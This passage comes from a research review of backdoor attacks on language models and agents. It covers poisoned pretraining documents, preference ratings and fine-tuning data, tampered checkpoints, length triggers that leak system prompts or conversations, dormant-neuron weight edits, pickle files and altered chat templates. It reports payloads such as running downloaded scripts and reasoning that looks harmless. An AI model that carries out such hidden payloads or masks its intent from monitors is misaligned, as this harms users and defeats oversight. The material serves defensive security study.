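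A fourth attack, meant to switch off refusals, failed. After safety training, the poisoned models were no less safe than clean ones, although the trigger often made their answers incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their models may have been too weak to learn this payload, since they trained them on only about 5% of the full corpus. The payload of meaningless text was much easier to plant and lasted through post-training even at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, or one million tokens out of 100 billion.

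Graf and colleagues poisoned smaller models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using text that favoured one company over a competitor, and found that the effect persisted less. At a 0.1% poisoning rate, their largest model preferred the attacker's company in 71.5% of comparisons after pretraining, against 52.5% for a clean model. Training on clean example answers reduced this gap from 19 percentage points to 2.6, but about 40% of the effect remained in the smallest model. The effect disappeared in the largest model when the poison had no labels marking questions and answers, and so looked most like ordinary comments.

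### Count or percentage

If an attacker has to control 0.1% of the tokens, they must poison a billion tokens in a trillion-token corpus, and the attack gets harder as corpora grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the attacker needs a fixed percentage of the corpus or only a fixed number of documents.

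The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model received about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a given amount of computing efficiently, so the larger models saw far more clean text. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each corpus at random positions. They also trained versions of the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 resulting combinations three times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

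Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then a long run of random tokens. The payload was again meaningless text, which researchers can measure without post-training. They used perplexity, which is high when a model assigns text a low probability. (A perplexity of 100 means, roughly, that the average token had a probability of 1%.) An increase of 50 after the trigger indicated visibly damaged text. By the end of training, the increase exceeded 200 in models of every size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed in all of them with 100.

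The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. For the 13-billion-parameter model, which trained on 260 billion tokens, the amount of poison was therefore

$$250 \times 1{,}680 = 420{,}000 \text{ tokens}, \qquad \frac{420{,}000}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.00016\%$$

The same 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's corpus and less than a twentieth of that share of the largest model's, and the attack worked on both models.

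A likely explanation is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so it does little to make the model unlearn the rule between poisoned documents. The effect of those documents can then add up, even though a smaller share of poison carries less weight in the average loss. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution.

According to Anthropic, which carried out the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, the backdoor had no effect in the two largest models until they had seen roughly 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The effect then rose steeply. This threshold may be why 100 documents weren't enough. In the smallest model the rise came later, at around 150 to 250 documents, so 250 was close to the minimum for that model. The number of documents needed is probably specific to this payload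 and these documents.

To check that the result wasn't limited to meaningless text, Souly and colleagues tried a backdoor that switches the model's output from English to German. They resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a checkpoint halfway through its pretraining, and varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%. Success again depended on the number of poisoned examples used in training. The attack required more of them when many were in the same batch (the group of examples used for one update of the weights), perhaps because the same amount of poison then contributed to fewer updates. It made no difference whether the poison came early or late in pretraining, as long as the researchers kept the size of the updates the same.

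An attacker still has to get the documents into the corpus. Anthropic considers this a bigger obstacle than the number of documents, since an attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer. The comments in the experiment by Graf and colleagues averaged fewer than 40 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, so 250 of them would contain about 3% as much poisoned text as 250 of the documents that Souly and colleagues used. Nobody has tested whether such short fragments, surrounded by other people's writing, would work as well, so the estimate of 190,000 pages may be too low.

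### Fine-tuning and further clean training

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data instead. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open assistant model, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples they needed. A formula they fitted to the results implies that the hundredfold increase would require only three or four more, though they caution that the form of such formulas depends heavily on the fitting method.

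The researchers repeated the language-switching attack on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. With datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 examples, the attack needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80% of the time. The number stayed in this range across dataset sizes only while the other training settings were the same. With 1,000 examples, changing the size of the training steps changed the number needed from 20 to 90.

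Clean training after the poisoning weakened the backdoors. In Pythia, the language-switching attack's success rate started at almost 100% and fell slowly over at least 1,700 further steps of clean pretraining. How fast it fell depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison into the earlier data, and they couldn't explain why. In Llama, when all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, the clean examples that followed eventually brought the success rate close to zero.

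Souly and colleagues also tried a rough imitation of safety training, in which models learned to answer in English even when the question was in German. This nearly eliminated the backdoor in Pythia, and 100 such examples cut its success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. The test favoured the defender, because the new examples taught almost the exact opposite of the payload, and a developer who doesn't know that a backdoor exists can't choose examples this well. Still, they acknowledge that they haven't demonstrated a complete attack, since they didn't test any of their pretraining backdoors against realistic post-training.

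### A backdoor that runs commands

The experiment in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* starts with a poisoned corpus and ends with a working agent. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens of filtered web text. They then gave each model clean post-training as a command-line agent, an agent that writes commands for a computer's terminal to run. The models learned first from example answers, many of them terminal commands, then from comparisons between safe and unsafe answers, and finally from rewards for commands that solved a task.

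The payload was a command to download a script from the attacker's web address and run it. The attacker can replace the script at any time, so the payload's effect can change after the model is trained. One trigger was any file path containing the name of a certain company. Such paths occur naturally in requests from the company's employees, so the attacker doesn't have to insert the trigger. The other trigger was a rare string of characters, which the researchers hid in text such as a pasted chat message or log file.

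Some of the poisoned documents imitated conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the payload. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a manual page, a forum answer or a note about a software change, as if running the command were normal procedure. At a 0.1% poisoning rate, the documents that stated the rule worked much better. After all the post-training, the largest model trained on them produced the payload at least once in 32 runs on 92.7% of requests with the file path and 10.5% of tasks with the rare string. With the imitated conversations, the rates were 3.2% and 0.0%.

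The researchers suggest that an imitated conversation teaches the model a habit of replying, whereas a stated rule is more like a fact about the world. Clean post-training teaches new habits and a new conversation format, which may overwrite the old habit. But it is unlikely to contradict the stated rule, which the model can apply even in a format it never saw during pretraining. In the largest model, the payload was much more common after the model learned the agent's format than right after pretraining, which fits this explanation. However, the rules appeared in 50 styles of document and the conversations in only 20, so some of the rules' advantage may come from greater variety.

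Stated rules also make filtering harder, since they contain no chat formatting to search for. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught a model a secret response to a secret prompt without including either in the corpus. They used an optimisation method to design other text that would teach the connection indirectly, and this text made up less than 0.005% of the tokens. Their aim was to let a dataset's owner use the secret to show that someone had trained on the data. But if an attacker used the method for a harmful payload, searching the corpus for the trigger or payload would find nothing.

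In the agent experiment, models trained without poison never produced the payload. Poisoned agents produced it in at most 0.06% of runs on tasks without the rare string, and never on a separate set of ordinary terminal tasks. They were also about as capable as unpoisoned agents. The largest poisoned agent got the first word of a command right on 67.2% of ordinary tasks, compared with 64.6% for the unpoisoned version.

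The gap between 92.7% and 10.5% is limited evidence of a difference between the two triggers, because the researchers tested them on different tasks. They tested the file path in requests to set up a computer system, where downloading and running a script is reasonable. They tested the rare string in unrelated tasks, such as searching files, and had removed any request to download or install something, so the payload was out of place there. The reported controls also don't include the same setup requests with other paths, so it's unclear how much of the 92.7% depends on the company's name.

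### One success in 32 runs

Both of these headline figures use the any-of-32 rule. The researchers justify it by noting that a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. With the same independent chance $p$ on every run, the rule gives a success rate of

$$1-(1-p)^{32}$$

Even a 1% chance per run becomes 27.5%. The single-run results are therefore much lower than the headline figures:

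| Parameters | Trigger | Payload in at least one of 32 runs | Payload in a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | File path | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion | File path | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion | File path | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| 0.6 billion | Rare string | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare string | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | Rare string | 10.5% | 1.8% |

These figures are averages over three models trained with different random seeds, and the results varied a lot between models. For the largest model size, the rate in individual runs ranged from 37.2% to 61.8% with the file path and from 0.2% to 4.0% with the rare string.

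The measured rates are lower than the formula predicts. With the rare string, a 1.8% chance on every run would give 44% over 32 runs, but the researchers found 10.5%, so the chance must differ from prompt to prompt. The payload never appeared on nearly 90% of tasks, and it appeared in about one run in six on the rest. With the file path, the formula predicts almost 100%, but the measured rate was 92.7%, so about 7% of requests were resistant. An attacker who repeats one prompt may therefore get nowhere, and would do better to try the trigger in many different tasks.

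Even the single-run rate of 50.9% is serious for an agent that can execute commands. The rare string is a much weaker threat at 1.8%, but could still matter if an attacker can place it where thousands of agents will read it.

### Why 250 documents were enough for one payload

The agent backdoor became much weaker when the researchers reduced the poison. They tested this on the largest model with the rare string and stated rules, using one seed. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the agent produced the payload at least once in 32 runs on 20.0% of tasks. This fell to 0.8% of tasks at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, and was 1.4% at 0.0005%. The slight increase is probably noise, since it is a difference of 8 versus 14 tasks out of 1,000. At those two lower poisoning rates, the payload appeared in 0.04% and 0.07% of single runs. In separate tests with just 250 poisoned documents, the finished agents never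 produced the payload, whatever the model size or trigger.

The agent experiment's weaker result at lower poisoning rates is compatible with the finding that a near-constant number of poisoned documents is enough. Souly and colleagues kept the number of poisoned documents fixed and varied the amount of clean text. In the agent experiment, the corpus stayed the same size, so the number and the percentage of poisoned documents fell together. The attack would be expected to weaken whether its success depends on the number or the percentage.

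The amount of text doesn't explain the difference. The lowest rate is 2,500 short documents with about 500,000 tokens in total, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced meaningless text. Post-training probably isn't the whole explanation either, because in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, one million poisoned tokens were enough to make models produce meaningless text even after post-training.

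The payload seems to matter most. When the payload is meaningless text, almost any sequence of tokens will do. The agent had to reproduce one particular command, including the correct web address, in a conversation format that did not appear in the poisoned data and in the middle of a task that called for something else.

A few additional runs give some reason to doubt that a constant number would suffice for such a payload. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 40 billion tokens produced the payload at least once on 20.8% of tasks, while the 4-billion-parameter model, trained on 100 billion tokens with the same number of documents, did so on 0.8%. The two figures should be closer if the number of documents alone decided the result. But each comes from a single training run, and at the 0.1% rate three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model ranged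 from 0.3% to 9.4%. There is good evidence that the number is nearly constant for the simpler payloads that Souly and colleagues tested, but whether this holds for agents that run commands remains an open question.

### Larger models and adaptable payloads

Neither study reached the scale of the most advanced models. Souly and colleagues stopped at 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, and the agents had at most 4 billion parameters. In the agent experiment, success rose with every increase in model size, and the researchers expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable. Three sizes are a weak basis for that prediction, especially since Graf and colleagues found that post-training removed more of the poison's influence from larger models. The two results can both be correct, because Graf and colleagues used smaller models and their payload was a preference, but they don't establish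 a trend that can safely be extended to a model hundreds of times larger.

Many commercial developers now add a phase of training on higher-quality text between pretraining and post-training. These experiments left that phase out, and its effect on a backdoor is unknown. Commercial post-training is also likely to be longer and more varied than in these studies, which would give a weak association more opportunity to fade.

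The payloads were also fixed. The attacker can change the downloaded script, but the model always had to produce essentially the same command, which works only where the agent has a terminal and can reach the attacker's address. A fixed command is easier for an operator to recognise and block before it runs. A more capable backdoor would make the model adapt its action to its environment, for instance by adding a subtle security flaw that fits the program a coding agent is editing. The agent experiment did not test whether poisoned pretraining data can create such behaviour or whether it would survive post-training.

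## Experiments that tamper with a model after pretraining

After pretraining, other people handle the model more directly, so an attacker no longer has to get text past a crawler and filters. Some people supply examples for fine-tuning, some rate the model's answers, some publish altered versions, and a few can write to the servers that store the weights. Many people could contribute a few examples, but these give an attacker only indirect influence, and far fewer people have the write access to the weights that gives nearly complete control.

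### Contributing fine-tuning examples

Developers collect fine-tuning examples from volunteers, contractors and public datasets, so a dishonest contributor has several ways to insert malicious ones. The contributor needs no computing power, since the developer runs the training, but must know how the developer formats the data. Souly and colleagues needed only 50 to 90 such examples to plant a simple payload in GPT-3.5 Turbo.

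Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) reached a similar number in *MetaBackdoor*, using the length of the input as the trigger. The poisoned examples are coherent, ordinary texts that happen to be long, each paired with the attacker's chosen answer. A model trained on them learns to give that answer whenever the input passes a certain number of tokens. The attacker has to count tokens roughly as the victim's model does, which public tools usually make possible. A filter that looks for strange words or hidden characters won't detect the trigger, because it involves no particular text.

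A transformer processes tokens in parallel, so developers give it information about each token's position, which a backdoored model can use to respond to length. Wen and colleagues tested which part of this information mattered in a model whose backdoor should activate at 90 tokens. They gave it inputs of 30 to 60 tokens and changed only the position numbers. Adding 40 or 80 to every position had no effect, and the model chose the attacker's label 24.2% of the time, its natural rate for that label. Doubling the spacing between positions raised the rate to 81.7%, and tripling it raised it to 100%. Adding padding that the model ignores also made no difference. The model had therefore learned to respond to the distance between token positions rather than the physical size of the input.

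Most of the tests used text classification on four open models with 4 to 7 billion parameters. The backdoor produced the attacker's label on more than 96% of triggered inputs, whereas a clean model chose that label for about 25%. On one of the four models, Gemma-3-4B, accuracy on ordinary news articles fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%. Accuracy fell more on a test of general knowledge, by about 5.6 percentage points. With just 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 91.4% of the time on average, although results varied noticeably between runs.

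Length is an odd trigger because long texts, like common words, appear throughout ordinary data. To test whether this weakens the backdoor, Wen and colleagues mixed 100 long texts with correct answers into the training data. The success rate fell to 78.1% for a backdoor triggered by one exact length, but was still 94.9% for one triggered by any length above a threshold. The broader condition may let the poisoned examples reinforce one another. The test is a poor guide to real datasets, which could contain thousands of long, correctly answered examples.

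Two other payloads are more serious than a wrong label. In the first, the model reveals its system prompt once the input is long enough. Wen and colleagues used only ten common system prompts in the poisoned data, but the model also revealed prompts that were not in its training data. In the second, the model leaks the user's conversation by outputting a call to an email tool with the conversation history as the message. A conversation gets longer with every message, so it can eventually cross the length threshold without anyone supplying a trigger.

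According to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026), the simulated email call succeeded in 75% of trials when the conversation was longer than 700 tokens. Wen and colleagues present it as a proof of concept whose reliability depends on the model, the format of the tool call and the kind of conversation. The figure of 90 examples comes from the classification tests. Training an agent to leak conversations may take more, because copying a whole conversation into a valid tool call is harder to learn than choosing a label.

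A threshold of 700 tokens, only about 500 words, would also be hard to hide, because an operator who tried out the agent for a few minutes would probably notice an unexplained email. An attacker could choose a much higher threshold, or require a particular word as well as a long input, a combination that Wen and colleagues also demonstrated. Requiring a word would make discovery less likely, but the backdoor would no longer activate by itself.

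Help Net Security reports that the length backdoor still succeeded about 40% of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task. The retraining clearly weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. Operators sometimes assume that fine-tuning a model on their own clean data will remove any problems, but an operator who relied on that here would still have a compromised model.

### Contributing human preference ratings

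In the first standard method of post-training on human comparisons, the developer trains a reward model on them, a separate network that predicts which answers people prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A dishonest rater, perhaps a crowd worker, could tamper with this training without any computing power or knowledge of the weights.

Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied backdoors planted through human feedback data in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. Their attacker writes requests for harmful content, adds a secret word, and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The attacker wants the word to switch off refusals for any request, including those on subjects the poisoned data didn't cover. This is more ambitious than making the model give a fixed answer, because the model has to generalize from the poisoned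 examples.

Rando and Tramèr ran the attack on Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons was enough to reduce the reward model's accuracy at recognising the harmful answer from 75% to 44% on requests with the trigger. The language model was harder to compromise because it learns only from the reward model's scores, so the backdoor has to survive two rounds of training. To achieve this, they had to poison about 5% of the comparisons. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, that means 5,000 dishonest ratings, more than a single rater could expect to contribute unnoticed.

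Their result is now partly out of date, because many developers have since adopted direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. Pathmanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, found that this method can be much easier to poison. They needed to poison as little as 0.5% of the data, compared with at least 4% for the older method. To reach 0.5%, they chose the comparisons with the most influence on training, which an ordinary rater would not have the information to do.

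*PoisonBench* (Fu et al., 2024) compared many models and found that larger ones were not inherently more resistant to poisoned preferences. The effect grew roughly with the logarithm of the poisoned share, so even small amounts of poison had some effect. All of these studies measure the poison as a percentage of the dataset. Souly and colleagues' experiments suggest that a fixed number of examples might be enough whatever the dataset's size, but they did not use preference ratings, so the same may not hold here.

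### Publishing an altered checkpoint

An attacker who publishes a checkpoint controls the whole training process, including the data, the method and the number of attempts. Anyone with an account on a model-sharing site can publish one. The attacker has to pay for the training and persuade people to use the model, and cannot control where or how they run it.

Two publications by Microsoft researchers applied this to coding agents in late 2026. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both lead to remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on somebody else's machine. Victims who use a poisoned dataset train the backdoor into their own model, while those who download a poisoned checkpoint get a model that the attacker has already trained. *Kerkoporta*, which shares three authors with *Trained to betray*,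 contains detailed measurements of attacks through poisoned checkpoints.

*Kerkoporta* backdoored two open reasoning models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, which write out intermediate steps before they act. Both are small enough to run on ordinary hardware, so people have a reason to download adapted versions. The fine-tuning data consisted of recorded coding sessions, some of which contained the trigger in a tool's output, followed by a harmful tool call. The three payloads were deleting the agent's working files, leaking every command the user runs, and opening the machine to remote connections. With the last two, the agent still finished its task, so the user might not notice anything.

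They then tested the agents on five open-source projects that were not used in training. Each agent received a harmless task and encountered the trigger in a file name or in a file's contents. With a poisoning rate of 50%, the payload ran successfully in 84.1% to 94.8% of trials, depending on the model and the payload. At 25%, the range was 32.7% to 63.4%. These rates are for single trials, so they are much stronger results than the any-of-32 figures from the pretraining experiment. Without the trigger, the payload almost never appeared, except in the larger model with the remote-access payload, which activated falsely in 25% of trials on one of the five projects.

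The attack used a lot of poisoned data. The researchers defined the poisoning rate relative to the clean sessions, and for each poisoned session they added a matching one without the trigger to teach the model when not to act. At the 50% rate, poisoned sessions made up about a quarter of all the training data. An attacker who controls the training can use that much, but an outside contributor to someone else's dataset could not. At the 25% rate, the attack already succeeded at least 85.9% of the time on tasks that resembled the training data, so anyone who tested the backdoor only on those tasks would have badly overestimated how well it worked on others.

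Planting the backdoor made the models worse at ordinary coding, which could put users off. The researchers repaired some of this damage with brief reinforcement learning, in which the models attempted clean tasks and a program rewarded correct solutions. The table gives average scores on two coding benchmarks and the success rate of the payload that leaks commands.

| Model | Version | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success |
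|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | Clean | 31.0% | 42.9% | not applicable |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Backdoored | 24.1% | 38.1% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Backdoored and repaired | 35.6% | 40.9% | 96.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Clean | 40.9% | 54.3% | not applicable |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Backdoored | 35.8% | 47.4% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Backdoored and repaired | 36.5% | 47.3% | 83.8% |

The repair worked well on the smaller model, which beat the clean version on one benchmark and came close on the other. An attacker could truthfully advertise that improvement, but the comparison favors the backdoored model because the clean one did not get the same extra training. The larger model hardly recovered by this measure. Much of its remaining loss came from tasks that ran out of time. When the researchers excluded those tasks, it came within about a point of the clean model on one benchmark and beat it on the other,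 though a user might still find it slow.

*Kerkoporta* takes the backdoor's survival as evidence that further training on good behaviour is not an effective defence. This evidence is weak, because the further training lasted at most 22 steps and the experimenters wanted the backdoor to survive. A defender would train for longer and might choose very different tasks.

Planting the backdoor in either model took only one data-centre graphics processor, and the repair took four. Expertise was the greater requirement, because the attack worked reliably only when the poisoned sessions included written reasoning in which the model explicitly acknowledged the trigger and the payload. Without that reasoning, success on the unfamiliar projects fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one.

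This requirement gives defenders an opportunity, since an operator who records an agent's reasoning could see in it what the model is about to do. That opportunity may not last. *Kerkoporta* cites another 2026 experiment, by Severi and colleagues, in which a poisoned model produced the attacker's output while its written reasoning looked harmless. Nobody has yet combined that technique with this attack.

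### One backdoor in several harnesses

In *Kerkoporta*, not knowing the victim's harness was only a partial obstacle for the attacker. The poisoned sessions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, and the researchers tested the same models without further training in the open-source harness Pi and in OpenAI's Codex.

| Harness | Attack success, smaller model | Attack success, larger model |
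|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (source of the poisoned sessions) | 97.0% | 91.0% |
| Pi (new to the model) | 74.0% | 77.0% |
| Codex (new to the model) | 37.3% | 63.0% |

Pi's tool for running commands closely resembles the one in Claude Code. Codex expects the command in a different form, which probably explains the larger drop. The models still succeeded 37% or 63% of the time in an unfamiliar harness, so they had learned something more general than one fixed string of output. An attacker who wants better coverage can run each harness, even a commercial one, with a local model and read exactly what the harness sends.

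The researchers also did the reverse and restricted a backdoor to a single harness. They trained the models to act only if the trigger was present and the list of available tools included one specific to Claude Code. With the tool on the list, the attack succeeded in 62.8% of trials for the smaller model and 95.0% for the larger. When they removed the tool, or ran the models in Pi, the attack never succeeded. An attacker could use this to target one group of users. A security team could also give a backdoored model the correct trigger and see nothing wrong because the team was using a different harness from the victim.

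### Backdoors that wait for the user to change the model

People who download a checkpoint often fine-tune it or compress it to fit on a smaller machine before using it. Some researchers have built backdoors that are triggered by these changes. The published checkpoint behaves well on every input, so even exhaustive testing of it would not reveal the payload.

In *Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs*, Gloaguen and colleagues (2025) demonstrated a backdoor that fine-tuning activates. During training, they repeatedly simulated a user's fine-tuning and adjusted the weights so that the bad behaviour would emerge after that simulated step, while the unaltered model stayed harmless and kept its general abilities. When a user later fine-tunes the model, the bad behaviour emerges even if the user's data is innocent.

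The payloads were unsolicited advertising, refusal of ordinary requests, and more frequent compliance with harmful ones. Gloaguen and colleagues do not need to know the victim's dataset, and their backdoors emerged after fine-tuning with various datasets, lengths of training and other settings. The attack needs more computing than ordinary poisoning because it simulates fine-tuning, and it requires an attacker who understands the method. The user's own training activates the backdoor, rather than weakening it as is usually hoped.

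Attackers can also exploit compression. Quantization stores each weight with fewer digits, which saves memory and slightly changes the model. Suppose a scheme rounds every weight to the nearest tenth. Weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3, so many different full-precision models turn into the same compressed model. In *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, Egashira and colleagues (2024) built models that behave normally at full precision but become malicious when quantized. The compressed models wrote insecure code, inserted chosen content into answers, or refused reasonable requests.

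The original attack worked on simple rounding schemes. More elaborate schemes adapt the rounding to each model, so the result is harder for an attacker to predict. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira et al., 2025) extended the attack to GGUF, a family of formats many people use to run models on their own computers. Compression raised the rate of insecure code by as much as 88.7 percentage points. A model-sharing site that tests only the full-precision upload would miss the attack, but a user who tests the compressed version could find it with ordinary inputs, because the payload no longer needs a secret phrase to trigger it.

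The evidence for such delayed backdoors in language models comes from these experiments. *BadBone* (2026) is sometimes also relevant, but its demonstration used image models, so it is not direct evidence about language models.

### Editing stored weights

The attacks described so far all use training to change the model's weights. An attacker who can write to the file that stores the weights can change them directly. Zeng, Severi and colleagues showed in *Lazare, veni foras* (Microsoft, November 2026) that changing fewer than ten neurons can be enough to plant a backdoor. A neuron is a small unit that combines its inputs according to its weights and passes on the result. The attack is called Lazarus because it uses dormant neurons, which respond so rarely that removing them barely changes the model's output.

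After the edit, these neurons remain almost inactive on ordinary input. When the trigger appears, they become strongly active, and each one pushes the model towards a particular token. A language model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so a chain of neurons can make it write a command one token at a time. The attacker needs roughly one neuron per token, so a short command that downloads and runs a script, like the payload in the pretraining experiment, is feasible.

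Lazarus has been described as an attack "without retraining", which is accurate for the model as a whole because only the edited weights change. Zeng and colleagues fitted those weights to examples of agent sessions with and without the trigger, which took little data and very little computing. On Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model NVIDIA built for terminal work, they edited seven neurons using 23 example sessions. The payload then appeared in 98.8% of test sessions with the trigger and in none of those without it.

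The paper describes two larger models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma-4-31B-IT, as equally vulnerable, but its figures for the Qwen model are lower. Editing six neurons produced the payload in 51.0% of triggered sessions when the edit was fitted on 23 examples, and in 83.7% when it was fitted on 2,393. The edited model's scores on mathematics and terminal benchmarks stayed close to the original's. The edit also partly worked in an agent format it had not been fitted to, where the agent produced exactly the intended action 40% of the time.

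TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a demonstration by Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers. He edited ten neurons in the Nemotron model and asked the agent to repair a faulty web server. The agent worked normally for three turns. Then the server returned the trigger, a common error message, and the agent issued a command to download and run an outside script. Like the company's file paths in the pretraining experiment, such an error occurs on its own during normal work.

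The idea came largely from an AI agent. According to Zeng and colleagues, Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model, discovered in February 2026 that dormant neurons could be edited one by one and chained together. TechRadar adds that Papailiopoulos had asked the agent to investigate whether someone could backdoor a model without retraining it. Skilled researchers framed the question and checked the answer, so this doesn't show that a novice could have done the same. But it suggests that expertise is becoming a weaker barrier to such attacks, and computing power was already a minor one.

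The main requirement is access to the model's weights before deployment, which an employee with permission to change them would have. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* relays Microsoft's warning that an outsider could also gain this access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system. Companies that train their own models are therefore exposed too. An attacker without such access can still download an open model, edit it and publish the altered copy, but as with any other poisoned checkpoint, someone has to choose to use it.

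Microsoft said it had not seen attackers use Lazarus. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, accepted that the research calls for preparation but objected that the "framing gets ahead of the evidence". He thought "sleeper agent" was too dramatic a name for a supply-chain attack. He also criticised Microsoft's advice to have AI agents audit model weights, because its announcement gave no operational detection rates, false alarm rates or costs. The paper tests a detector on edited checkpoints, but those tests don't address his further point that a real attacker might design an edit to evade the scanner.

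His criticism applies more to the advice and the presentation than to the attack. The experiments give good evidence that a tiny edit can control an agent while leaving its benchmark scores almost unchanged, but none about how often attackers get the necessary access or whether they would choose to edit the weights once they had it. An intruder who can write to a company's model storage may find it simpler to plant ordinary malware. Editing the weights would make more sense for someone who expects the company to scan its software carefully but load the model file without comparing it with the original.

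## Demonstrated backdoors in the files, memory and tools around a model

A model with clean weights can still show backdoored behaviour if an attacker changes the file that stores the weights, the template that formats its conversations, the records it retrieves, or the instructions that come with its tools and projects.

Much of the evidence comes from security demonstrations, in which researchers build an attack and run it against a system they control. A single success shows that the attack can work under the stated conditions, but not how many attackers use it or how often it would work on systems set up differently. Some researchers also measure success rates over thousands of inputs, but they usually start with access that a real attacker would first have to obtain.

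### Model files that run code

To share a model, a developer converts it from objects in memory into a file, and the recipient's computer rebuilds the objects from that file. Pickle, a widely used format from the programming language Python, stores instructions for the rebuilding, which Python carries out in order when someone loads the file. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that some of these instructions can fetch a function from elsewhere on the machine and call it with inputs taken from the file. Legitimate models use this ability to rebuild complicated objects, but an attacker can use it to run system commands.

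The attacker's code normally runs with the permissions of the person who loaded the file. It could copy passwords, or change the model in memory even when the weights in the file are clean. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists several other ways of saving a model that have the same weakness. One is the pickle-based format used by the standard save function in PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library.

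The safetensors format avoids the problem by storing only data. Its files contain the model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them, and the loading program copies the numbers into place. The format has no instruction for calling a function, so an attacker would need to find a bug in the loading program to run code. This protects the user's machine from software implants, but the numbers can still contain a learned backdoor.

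Pickle is still common. Qin and colleagues found pickle-based files in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. *PickleBall* (2025) reports that publishers often keep the pickle file when they add a Safetensors version, and it counted 1.7 billion monthly downloads from repositories that contain both. That figure doesn't measure how many people loaded the pickle file.

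A restricted loader makes pickle safer by refusing to call any function that isn't on an approved list, but some harmless models need other functions. Qin and colleagues report that one such loader failed on 51 of 252 harmless models. Scanners that inspect a file before loading can also flag harmless models, because the same function can be harmless in one file and malicious in another. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, wrongly flagged 177 of the 706 harmless models in their test. Users who see so many false alarms may start to ignore them, which is risky because Hugging Face has hosted malicious pickle files.

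### Chat templates that add instructions

The GGUF file format, popular for running compressed models at home, also stores weights as data, but a GGUF file usually includes a chat template, which is a small program. The template runs on every request and marks where each message begins and who wrote it, so that the model receives text in the layout it saw during training. The template language includes conditions and loops to handle tools and other optional features. Someone who edits the template can therefore add text to the model's input without the user seeing it.

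*BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple version of this attack. The attacker publishes a copy of a model, or just its tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens and carries the template), with an altered template. This template adds a sentence to every system prompt, telling the model to give a certain answer whenever the trigger appears. The attacker can't change the weights or training data or access the victim's servers. The attack works only if the victim downloads this copy and uses its template.

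The experiments covered five text-classification tasks, such as sorting film reviews into positive and negative. The test sets contained equal numbers of examples from every class, including the one the attacker wanted, so a clean model would give the attacker's label about half the time on a two-class task. The table shows how often each model gave the attacker's label when the trigger was a single word.

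| Model | Film reviews (2 classes) | News (4 classes) | Products (6 classes) | Encyclopedia topics (14 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected without the attack | 50.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% | 7.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99.6% | 100.0% | 35.6% | 93.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.9% | 76.5% | 46.3% | 34.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 47.0% | 79.4% | 30.7% | 54.7% |
| GPT-4o mini (emulated) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 92.5% | 100.0% |

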